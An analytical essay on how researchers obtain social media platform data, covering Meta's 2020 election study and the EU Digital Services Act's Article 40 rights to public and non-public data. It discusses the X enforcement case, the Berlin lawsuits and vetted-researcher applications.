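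Facebook said the extension broke its rules against scraping, or automated data collection without permission. It also said the extension gathered information about people who had not agreed to it. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Facebook cited its obligations under a privacy order that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had imposed after Cambridge Analytica. Input reported that the FTC then wrote to Facebook that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research".

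Facebook took away the researchers' other access along with the extension, when it could have objected to the extension alone. This gave everyone else who used its data a reason not to collect any independently. The case is more worrying than an ordinary dispute over scraping because independently collected data are one of the few ways to check what a company supplies.

From 2021, Twitter (now X) let approved academics collect up to 10 million posts a month for free. In February 2023, it announced the end of free access, and it later closed the academic programme. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *The Accountability Paradox*, put the new prices at $100 to $5,000 a month, with a limit of 1 million posts at the top price. At that rate, the old academic allowance would have cost $50,000 a month.

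Many projects ended as a result, including Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts. Burnat and Davidson do not say how many ended, and the full effect on research is hard to measure because there is no record of the studies that nobody could afford to start. X announced a new interface for researchers in January 2024 but had given no details or launch date by that December.

Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was already running. Nick Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, described it in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* as a searchable collection of public posts from Facebook and Instagram, including Facebook groups and events.

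The library was better than CrowdTangle in some ways, such as showing how many times people had viewed a post. But researchers had to apply for access, and journalists at commercial news organisations, who had relied on CrowdTangle, were not eligible. Burnat and Davidson also rated access to Meta's older and real-time data as "limited". The library was therefore of little help to newspaper reporters trying to find out which false stories were spreading just before the election.

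### How well the platforms' reasons hold up

Privacy is a good reason to restrict some data. Records of what a named person has read or whom they follow can be used to harm that person. Restricting access to researchers was not a sufficient safeguard, because Cambridge Analytica obtained its data through an academic.

The privacy argument is much weaker for public posts, which made up most of what researchers collected through Twitter's interface and CrowdTangle. It is also hard to reconcile with the access that companies sell. Burnat and Davidson compared X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta, and rated commercial partners' data access as "extensive" at all four. If privacy were the main concern, the companies would presumably have restricted those partners too.

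Serving data to outsiders costs money, and Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, complained that bots were abusing the free interface. These were reasons to check who was using the interface and to charge heavy commercial users, but they do not explain why Twitter closed a programme whose members it had already vetted.

Burnat and Davidson suggest another motive. They found that platforms tended to restrict access at about the time they introduced new AI systems, and argue that companies became less open to scrutiny as they relied more on AI. The pattern is suggestive, but some of the events they link are not close in time. They connect the end of free access to Twitter's data with the chatbot Grok, which appeared about nine months later. A simpler explanation is that companies saw the data as increasingly valuable and wanted to be paid for it. Reddit, for example, began charging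 24 cents per thousand requests in July 2023, or about $12,000 a year for a typical research project.

### Who controlled the 2020 election study

In 2020, Meta began its most ambitious collaboration with academics, a project to measure how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans' political attitudes during that year's presidential election. Meta and 17 outside academics divided control of the project.

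| Part of the study | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Team | The two leaders chose the other 15 | Knew the leaders through Social Science One |
| Money | Took no pay from Meta for the project | Paid for recruitment, participants and data collection |
| Questions | Had the final say on plans for analysis | Helped design the studies and could refuse requests |
| Data | Reviewed Meta's code but never held raw data on individuals | Collected data with the survey organisation NORC and prepared the raw platform data |
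| Publication | Controlled the text | Could remove confidential or personal information but not block a paper |

These terms were generous. Facebook (2020) publicly gave up any veto over publication, leaving it only a right to redact. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder for anyone to hide an unwelcome result. Meta also put anonymised data in a university archive, where other scientists could apply to rerun the analyses.

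Joshua Tucker of NYU, one of the academics' two leaders, told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) that "it was crucial to our independence" that nobody take Facebook's money. This applied only to the project. In disclosures attached to a working paper from the study, six of the outside academics, including both leaders, reported direct research funding from Meta.

The election researchers also had less access to data because they refused to be paid. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. The election researchers would not do this, so they had to ask Meta's staff to run analyses, and sometimes watched on a shared screen.

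### What the study found

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), describes an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For three months, the researchers changed the feeds of a random half of these users to reduce how many posts they saw from friends, groups and Pages that shared their political leanings. Such posts made up 36.2% of what this half saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

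Seeing fewer like-minded posts on Facebook had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but small effects. The researchers could not rule out that years of Facebook use had already shaped people's views, or that seeing more like-minded posts would harm people more than seeing fewer helped them.

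*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes two other experiments that found similarly little effect on polarisation. In one, users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. They spent less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. In the other, Meta removed reshared posts from users' feeds. Users then saw less political news and knew less about the news.

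The fourth paper used data on 208 million American users to describe who saw political news. Liberals and conservatives saw largely different sources, and most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences.

Papers continued to appear for years. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Other results were less favourable to Meta. The *US 2020 Election Study* page of CSMaP, the NYU centre that Tucker helps run, lists a 2025 working paper in which people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the election became slightly happier, and a 2026 paper on networks of accounts that used false identities. These networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of its active American adults,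 and three of the 49 networks accounted for most of that reach.

### "Independence by permission"

Meta and the academics invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings, read internal documents and did 41 interviews. In a commentary in *Science*, he concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission" and the project should not be a model for others.

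Wagner explained this judgement to Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the design and interpretation of the studies that went ahead, but Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds. They could switch off parts of Facebook or change the order of posts, but Meta also refused to let them invent and test features that might reduce polarisation or false beliefs. This refusal is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise not to restrict the academics' questions.

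The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but would probably not volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, written without that data, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, and that another team was working with a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

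In Columbia Journalism Review's more favourable account, several researchers and Wagner said Meta had provided virtually all the data requested and had not tried to influence the research. The two accounts are compatible if the academics had learned what Meta would allow and mostly asked for that.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers early. This had innocent reasons, since the experiments were easier to analyse and more likely to interest leading journals. But as a result, the first headlines were about how little Facebook mattered, while the paper on deceptive networks came out more than five years after the election.

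Meta encouraged that reading. Clegg wrote that the experiments, like earlier evidence, showed little sign that Meta's features "alone" caused harmful polarisation. Wagner said no serious researcher had claimed they did, and agreed with *Science* that Clegg had gone beyond the findings. Meta had wanted to publish the statement before the papers, but held it back when the academics' leaders objected. Critics argued in Just Security that much of the news coverage had still repeated Meta's position. Even when a contract protects what researchers write, the company can describe their work differently to a much larger audience.

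The same influence may operate across the field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. 20% of the papers disclosed such a tie.

Papers with industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This does not prove that companies steered anyone, because the definition of a tie is broad and companies may have been more willing to help scientists who were already interested in users' behaviour. But the pattern fits what Wagner saw, since research on users' choices threatens a platform less than research on its design.

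Few researchers have had even the choice that the election team had. In CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), Tucker and a colleague wrote that experiments on a platform's features generally need its collaboration, "which rarely happens". They were commenting on an experiment that used a browser extension to re-order people's feeds without the platform's help and, unlike Meta's, changed hostility between parties. The Ad Observatory had also used a browser extension, so researchers who follow the experiment's example may face the same risk of losing their accounts.

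### The emergency changes to the feed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised new doubts about the experiment with chronological feeds in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment compared the chronological feed with the ordinary algorithmic one, so Meta had altered one side of the comparison while the experiment was running. The paper reporting the experiment did not mention the changes.

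Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day. The experiment had found that these sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological feed. Some of that difference may therefore have come from emergency measures that Meta later removed.

The fall overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency changes caused all of it and affected only the algorithmic feed, the gap without them would have been about 32%, by a rough calculation. The algorithm would still have reduced exposure to untrustworthy content, but by less than readers of the paper would have thought. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the two analyses defined untrustworthy sources differently and the amount of election misinformation was changing.

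The researchers had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This general caution was fair, but it did not tell readers that the system had changed during the experiment. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

The argument later widened to the whole project. In November 2025, two of its academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), agreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* that companies had too much power over access to data. But they strongly rejected claims that recent research had let industry partners control how researchers coded their variables, or had served to absolve platforms of responsibility. Critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the academics had relied on Meta's own systems for classifying users and content,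 and that this made the findings harder to replicate.

Nyhan and colleagues used an internal Facebook system to estimate each user's politics. They disclosed this and checked its scores against what users reported about themselves. The academics decided how to use the scores, but they could not build an alternative from the raw data, and neither can anyone who doubts them.

Bagchi and colleagues could raise the problem because they had the Social Science One dataset, which Meta had supplied under a separate agreement. Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022, so researchers could not use it to repeat the check for the 2024 election. The team hoped that laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act would make independent audits easier, and wanted platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms.

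## The European right to public platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) made some of this access a legal duty. Article 40(12), which began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023, requires them to give researchers data that any visitor can see. Although the data is public, tracing a network of fake accounts requires software that collects posts in bulk, and platforms had been blocking such software or charging for it.

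### Who can ask, and for what

The duty applies to platforms and search engines that average more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the European Commission has designated them. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube were among the first. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

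Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. They need not work at a university, and nonprofit organisations can apply. Researchers can request only the data they need, and must use it to study "systemic risks" in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health or children.

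Publicly accessible data means data shown in the platform's own interface, such as posts, replies, likes and public profiles. Platforms must supply it "without undue delay", and in real time where that is technically possible. Researchers who want non-public data must use a separate procedure.

None of these conditions lets a platform approve what researchers publish. On paper, Article 40(12) gives researchers more freedom to publish than OpenAI's published contract terms give evaluators.

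### The company as gatekeeper

Researchers apply to the platform itself, whose staff decide whether the applicant qualifies and whether a study of the company's own risks needs the data. If they refuse, the researcher can complain to the Commission or a national authority. But the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that the Commission will not give an opinion on a single case, and only assesses whether complaints point to a systemic infringement. A company can therefore turn away one applicant at little risk. A long delay may have the same effect as a refusal, since it can ruin a study of an election.

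The best evidence of how a platform used this position is the Commission's December 2025 decision against X. It is public only because a US House of Representatives committee published a partly redacted copy in January 2026. Marsh and Seiling (2026) analysed that copy in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Both work for organisations that campaign for or study researchers' access, but much of the evidence they describe came from X's internal documents.

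For the first five months of the duty, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Most other acceptance figures are redacted, so that month may not be typical. X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. They often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but required applicants to answer within two weeks.

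X gave the researchers it accepted the same access as customers who paid $5,000 a month, with quotas that the Commission considered too low. It steered those it rejected towards its paid services. Its terms also banned scraping, so rejected researchers could not collect the same public posts themselves without breaking those terms.

Other platforms were selective too. According to Burnat and Davidson, TikTok demanded more documentation than scientific journals typically do and mostly approved projects on users' behaviour or on the platform's positive effects. Meta's Content Library was free but open only to applicants with an institutional affiliation. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's later position that platforms cannot refuse researchers under Article 40(12) solely because they lack an affiliation. Reddit approved about 34% of the publicly documented applications.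 Burnat and Davidson also found reports that Reddit reviewed research before publication, but could not confirm that this was a general rule.

### Scores for four platforms

Burnat and Davidson also rated the four platforms on eight requirements derived from Article 40 as a whole. Their sources, dating from January 2018 to December 2024, were platforms' policies and technical documentation, regulatory filings, transparency reports and published accounts of researchers' experiences. "None" meant that a platform had not addressed a requirement. "Non-compliant", a worse rating, meant that its policy contradicted the requirement, for example by making researchers submit their work for review before publication.

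| Requirement | X | Reddit | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher access | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Data for assessing systemic risks | Low | Low | None | Low |
| No commercial use restrictions | Non-compliant | Compliant | Non-compliant | Partial |
| Secure access environment | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant | Compliant |
| Transparent application process | Non-compliant | Partial | Non-compliant | Partial |
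| Cost of access | Partial | Partial | Partial | Compliant |
| Historical data | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Non-compliant |
| Real-time data | Non-compliant | Partial | Non-compliant | Partial |

In a wider survey of 19 services, Burnat and Davidson converted such ratings into points, from 100 for "compliant" down to −25 for "non-compliant". On that scale, the ratings in the table average about 59 for both Reddit and Meta, 16 for X and 13 for TikTok. Reddit tied with Meta even though the DSA's access duty did not apply to Reddit at the time, so the scores are not enough to show that the law made platforms more open.

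They also cannot establish that a platform broke the law. Several requirements do not match the paragraphs that Burnat and Davidson cite for them. For instance, they list independent researcher access under Article 40(1), which gives data to public authorities. They also list real-time data under Article 40(7), but that duty is in Article 40(12).

The larger problem is that public documents contain little about how a company treats applications. Burnat and Davidson wrote that X directed researchers to its paid services, but they did not describe X's separate process for DSA applications. The Commission learned how that process worked from internal records and from more than 20 researchers and experts. X's published terms did not contain the data needed to calculate the 4.7% acceptance rate.

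### The Commission's case against X

The Commission issued preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and fined it €120 million on December 5, 2025, the first fine under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for restricting researchers' access to public data. The rest was for X's misleading blue checkmarks and its inadequate archive of advertisements.

X had given several reasons for its refusals, including data protection, which it cited when rejecting researchers outside the EU. The Commission answered that the research must concern risks in the EU but the researcher can live anywhere, and that X is responsible for making any transfer of data abroad lawful.

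X also argued that research must be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU, and about how X works rather than how people misuse it. Under this reading, X could refuse a study of foreign influence campaigns in several countries' elections, even if some of those countries were EU members. The Commission replied that such a study can help explain how the same groups target European voters, and that systemic risks can come from how people use a platform as well as from its design.

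The Commission found that a contractual ban on scraping was "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". Researchers who meet the conditions may scrape public data without asking first. Marsh and Seiling point out that X can still detect and block them, and that they would then have to contact the company and prove that they qualify. X therefore keeps some control over access, but researchers can start work without waiting for its approval.

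X and its owners filed three court challenges on February 16, 2026, including one from Elon Musk personally, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026) summarises the one by X.AI Holdings. The company argues that the Commission read obligations into Article 40(12) about the scope and manner of access that the article does not contain, and that the fine did not account for the novelty of the alleged offence.

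The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, although X is right that Article 40 does not mention prices. If X could charge researchers its ordinary commercial rate, the article would give them nothing they could not already buy. The argument about quotas is less clear, because a company could supply data promptly and free of charge and still reasonably limit the volume. The Commission did not uphold every complaint, and found no breach in how long X's access lasted.

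X had to submit a plan for complying with the Digital Services Act. The Commission required X to drop its restrictive eligibility rules, provide free access without undue delay, let researchers request larger quotas and stop banning independent collection. The Commission accepted the plan in mid-July 2026 and called the measures "an important step" in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry them out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

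### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

On October 24, 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access. It said their burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Even researchers accepted by a company can therefore end up with data as flawed as the Social Science One dataset.

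Preliminary findings are accusations, which a company can answer before the Commission decides. The company can also avoid a fine by offering binding commitments. AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, made such commitments in June 2025, including on researchers' access to public data.

Meta has settled only part of its case. On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make illegal content easier to report and moderation decisions easier to challenge. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* that the findings on researchers' access were still unresolved after 13 months. One reason for the delay may be that a reporting button is easier to specify and check than fair treatment of research applications. The Commission also had other priorities. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026)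 of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, identified children's safety and addictive design as the main themes of that year's enforcement.

### The Berlin lawsuits

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections and public debate, asked X in 2024 for data on online debate around the coming German election. It sued X on February 4, 2025, instead of waiting for the Commission, and within 72 hours the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide access, Euronews (2025) reported.

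The court lifted the order after a hearing in May, so X did not have to hand over the data, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. The court ruled that DRI had waited too long to sue for the case to count as urgent. DRI had answered X's repeated questions about its application instead of suing, which weakened its case.

DRI applied again on November 5, 2025, this time setting X strict deadlines. It requested public data from January to June 2026 to look for foreign manipulation and coordinated fake accounts around Hungary's April election. X refused on December 12, a week after the Commission fined it for obstructing researchers. DRI sued five days later. A different judge at the Regional Court dismissed the case, holding that the court lacked jurisdiction.

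On February 17, 2026, Berlin's higher court overturned that ruling and ordered X to provide the data without quotas until June 30. It treated refusing data as comparable to a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured party can sue where the harm occurs. This matters because most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, where lawsuits are expensive and few research projects could afford to lose one, as Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. They work for DRI and the legal nonprofit that supported its case.

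X argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". The court answered that the DSA allows civil society organisations to do research, and that having political aims does not disqualify them. X also called DRI's data protection measures insufficient without saying why, but the court found them adequate. Musk responded publicly, "We are open sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want." The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* pointed out that DRI wanted data about posts, such as their reach and engagement. The code that ranks posts would not have supplied this data.

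The ruling recognised a right that researchers can enforce without the Commission. But other German courts do not have to follow it, and Peers noted in October that case law had not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA in this way. The Berlin court also rejected DRI's request to threaten X in advance with penalties of up to €250,000, because German procedure does not allow such a threat with this kind of order.

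### From duty to remedy

The Commission's case against X has taken more than three years from the start of the duty.

| Step | Date | Time since the duty began |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings | July 2024 | About 11 months |
| Fine | December 2025 | 27 months |
| Commission accepts X's plan | July 2026 | Almost 35 months |
| Deadline for carrying out the plan | January 2027 | Almost 41 months |

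DRI got its order 104 days after it applied, and by then it had missed the first seven weeks of the period for which it wanted live data. The order could cover earlier posts, but any that users or X had already deleted might be gone. A lawsuit is much faster than a Commission case, but it helps one applicant with one project, whereas the Commission can make a platform change its rules for everyone.

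There is more evidence that enforcement clarified researchers' rights than that it gave them data. X refused DRI access a week after the fine. DRI's first court order produced no data, and Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, writing 17 days after the second, did not mention receiving any. X's plan could make a larger difference, but X has until January to carry it out. If the Commission then published X's acceptance rate and response times, researchers could compare the rate with the 4.7% of May 2024. They would also need to check the data, since X could approve every application and still supply incomplete data.

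## The European right to non-public platform data

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a way to get data that public posts don't reveal, such as who saw a post, why an algorithm recommended it and what the platform did after a user complained. Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority that vets them. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal demand called a reasoned request.

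This right took effect more than two years after the right to public data, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules. It adopted them in July 2025, and applications opened that October. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, contains these rules, which range from the contents of an application to the appointment of a mediator.

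### What researchers can request

The delegated act lists examples of data that researchers can ask for, including users' networks of contacts, records of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, the results of tests of new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Some of this, such as the data on contacts and the logs of changes, would have helped the academics who studied the 2020 US election with Meta.

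But those academics could change people's feeds and measure the effect, which Article 40(4) does not provide for. The article covers access to data, so researchers can request the results of experiments that a platform has already run, but they cannot make it run a new one.

The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess what platforms do about them. By August 2026, the rules covered 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The three newest, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, have until January 2027 to comply. Researchers could then, for example, ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources. Many conversations with ChatGPT do not use the search function that brought it under the DSA, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026).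 They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled this.

### An application for TikTok's data

On October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities applied for data from TikTok. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) is a candid account of their team's experience.

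The team wanted to study how paid influencers and political live streams had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. It linked this question to a systemic risk named in the DSA, negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks, which supported the link.

Some of the posts the team requested were public but hard to collect because of faults in TikTok's research interface. The delegated act allows requests for data available from another source if applicants can justify them, for instance by showing that the other source is unreliable. The team also asked for non-public data, including posts that users had reported, records of sharing outside the platform, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

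Researchers in the EU can apply to the coordinator in their own country or to the one where the platform has its European base. The team applied to the Dutch authority, which could only give an initial opinion. Only Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, could decide on the application, because TikTok's European base is in Ireland.

Applicants must meet all seven conditions in Article 40(8), which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces in full. The table summarises them, with examples of evidence from the delegated act.

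| Condition in Article 40(8) | Possible evidence | Outcome for the Dutch team |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Affiliation with a research organisation | Employment contract | Not met |
| (b) Independence from commercial interests | Signed declaration | Not met |
| (c) Disclosure of funding | Funder, amount and duration | Apparently met |
| (d) Ability to protect the data | Security measures, assessment of privacy risks | Not met |
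| (e) Data and time frame necessary and proportionate | Reasons for the choice of data | Not met |
| (f) Research on systemic risks or measures against them | Description of the planned work | Apparently met |
| (g) Commitment to publish results free of charge | Written commitment | Not met |

Coimisiún na Meán refused the application on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days. One reason was that the team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because the documents it sent were not in English or Irish. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that the regulator assesses only documents in those languages.

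Other problems would have been harder to fix. The team had written its security and data management plans to the standard that had won its members research grants, but Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that this was not enough because someone could challenge the regulator's decision in court. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A team from several universities may also need contracts that settle who is liable for a leak.

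Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blamed themselves for the refusal. They had applied partly to test the system, before the regulators had published much guidance. But two members of the team had joined a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 would work, so the team was probably better prepared than most applicants. The refusal suggests that good academic practice falls well short of what the procedure requires, though one case cannot establish that the Irish regulator is too strict.

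### From approval to data

If the regulator had approved the application, it would have made the applicants vetted researchers for that project only and sent TikTok a reasoned request. Such a request sets when access must begin and end and what form it will take. The coordinator must also publish an overview on the portal.

A platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment, and it can do so on only two grounds. The first is that it has no access to the data, perhaps because the data is encrypted. The second is that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". In either case, it must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose.

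The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. When a platform objects on grounds of security or trade secrets, the coordinator must consider whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned form of access already prevents it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are not a ground for automatic refusal, though they may justify stricter safeguards.

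Under negotiated access, a company judges for itself whether its secrets matter more than an outsider's research, but under the European right it has to persuade a public authority. The authority may know much less than the platform about the platform's systems, but it can consult experts who have no ties to either side.

A platform that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation, which the coordinator may decline. The platform pays all the costs, and if the two sides cannot agree, the coordinator's decision stands. The researcher takes part only if the coordinator invites them. Either side can also go to court at any point. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, platforms can challenge an Irish reasoned request through the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law.

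| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Platform requests an amendment | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Platform requests mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If each step takes the full time, the process lasts about 33 weeks. This excludes public holidays, extensions, lawsuits and the time the platform needs to deliver the data. Researchers who want live data on an election campaign would therefore have to apply most of a year in advance.

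The coordinator also chooses whether the platform sends the data to the researchers or provides it through an interface. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a protected computer system in which researchers analyse the data without receiving a copy. The platform or another company may run this system, which must have enough computing power for the project and keep logs of who used it. If the platform runs it, the platform might learn from the logs what the researchers are investigating before they publish. The delegated act has no specific rule against this.

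Platforms cannot restrict standard analytical tools or demand that researchers delete data, unless the reasoned request specifies this. They must also supply documents that explain the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes. Such documents might have helped researchers notice sooner that Facebook's Social Science One data left out about half of its American users. But the delegated act contains no procedure for checking that the data is complete. The platform only has to notify the coordinator that it has given access. Regulators can demand data themselves to check a platform's compliance with the DSA, but they would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

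### Who controls the research and its results

Platforms have no role in selecting vetted researchers and cannot end their access. A platform that suspects a researcher of breaking the conditions can tell the coordinator, which must investigate and hear the researcher's response before it withdraws access. Facebook, by contrast, could disable the accounts of the Ad Observatory's researchers on its own.

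Under the European Commission's delegated act, applicants must declare independence only from commercial interests "relevant to the specific project". A scientist with a grant from Meta for a different study might qualify, depending on how broadly the coordinator interprets "relevant". Many experienced researchers have such ties, so a broad interpretation would exclude people who know the platforms well, while a narrow one would let companies keep some influence over the field.

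Researchers must also belong to a research organisation, which EU law defines as a university or other body whose main purpose is research, or education that includes research. This excludes some campaign groups and other nonprofits that can request public data.

The publication condition is unusually favourable to researchers. Article 40(8)(g) requires vetted researchers to commit to making their results public, free of charge and within a reasonable period, "subject to the rights and interests of the recipients of the service concerned". The recipients are the platform's users, whose privacy researchers must protect. The condition does not mention the platform's interests, and nothing in Article 40 lets a platform review a paper before publication. Vetted researchers therefore do not have to negotiate for the right to publish, as METR and Apollo Research have had to.

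Platforms could regain some control through confidentiality agreements. When coordinators set the terms of access, they must take trade secrets into account, and they can consider any non-disclosure agreement proposed between the researcher and the platform. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) told researchers to consider such agreements if they want commercially sensitive data. It would be reasonable for an agreement to keep only the raw data secret, but covering conclusions as well would defeat the purpose of the publication duty. Much therefore depends on which terms the regulator accepts.

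Even without such an agreement, other scientists may be unable to check the results. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that researchers may not be allowed to show sensitive data to anyone outside their team, including journal reviewers. They suggest that journals may need new forms of peer review for this work.

### What happened after applications opened

Between March and May 2025, Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers about their plans to apply for non-public data. Of these, 103 expected to apply within a year of the opening. They planned 602 applications in total, including 448 in the first six months.

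By May 19, 2026, almost seven months after applications opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49 in total, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of the 448 applications that roughly 100 people had said they would submit, although the survey was informal and measured intentions, so it was never a reliable forecast. Most applications requested data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising transparency, and AI features.

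Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, said in May that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). That still seemed to be true four months later. In a talk on September 16, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that coordinators were examining applications closely and asking researchers several rounds of questions, but had approved none (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*).

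If so, no platform had yet received a reasoned request, so there could have been no formal amendment requests, mediation, data deliveries or publications based on the data. The limit of 80 working days had passed for all 49 applications that the Commission counted in May. The coordinators must have refused each one, extended its deadline or sent it back for more work, but the Commission did not say in its May update how many they had refused.

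One report conflicts with this. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on September 4 that the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries are taking readers away from news sites. But AlgorithmWatch's announcement, *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, mentions only a request to Google for data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Weller's statement also came 12 days after theirs, so they may have meant only that AlgorithmWatch was using the procedure.

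### Why the right is hard to use

In the Irish survey, 58% of researchers named secure funding as an obstacle, more than named any other. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications, and another 20% had funding that was still in progress or depended on getting the data. A funder may hesitate to pay for a study that a regulator could refuse, but researchers need money to prepare a convincing application. Only 39% had access to a secure processing environment.

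Researchers also have to guess what data exists. Platforms must publish catalogues of data that researchers can request, including data on the risks the platforms have identified. The catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may request unlisted data. Weller called the existing catalogues highly superficial and said that researchers must imagine what a platform might record. Applicants have to describe the data they want and explain why they need it, which is difficult if they have never seen it. The academics in Meta's election study had a similar problem, even though they could talk to the company's researchers.

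Published overviews of approved requests should eventually make this easier by showing later applicants what others obtained, but the first applicants will have no overviews to consult.

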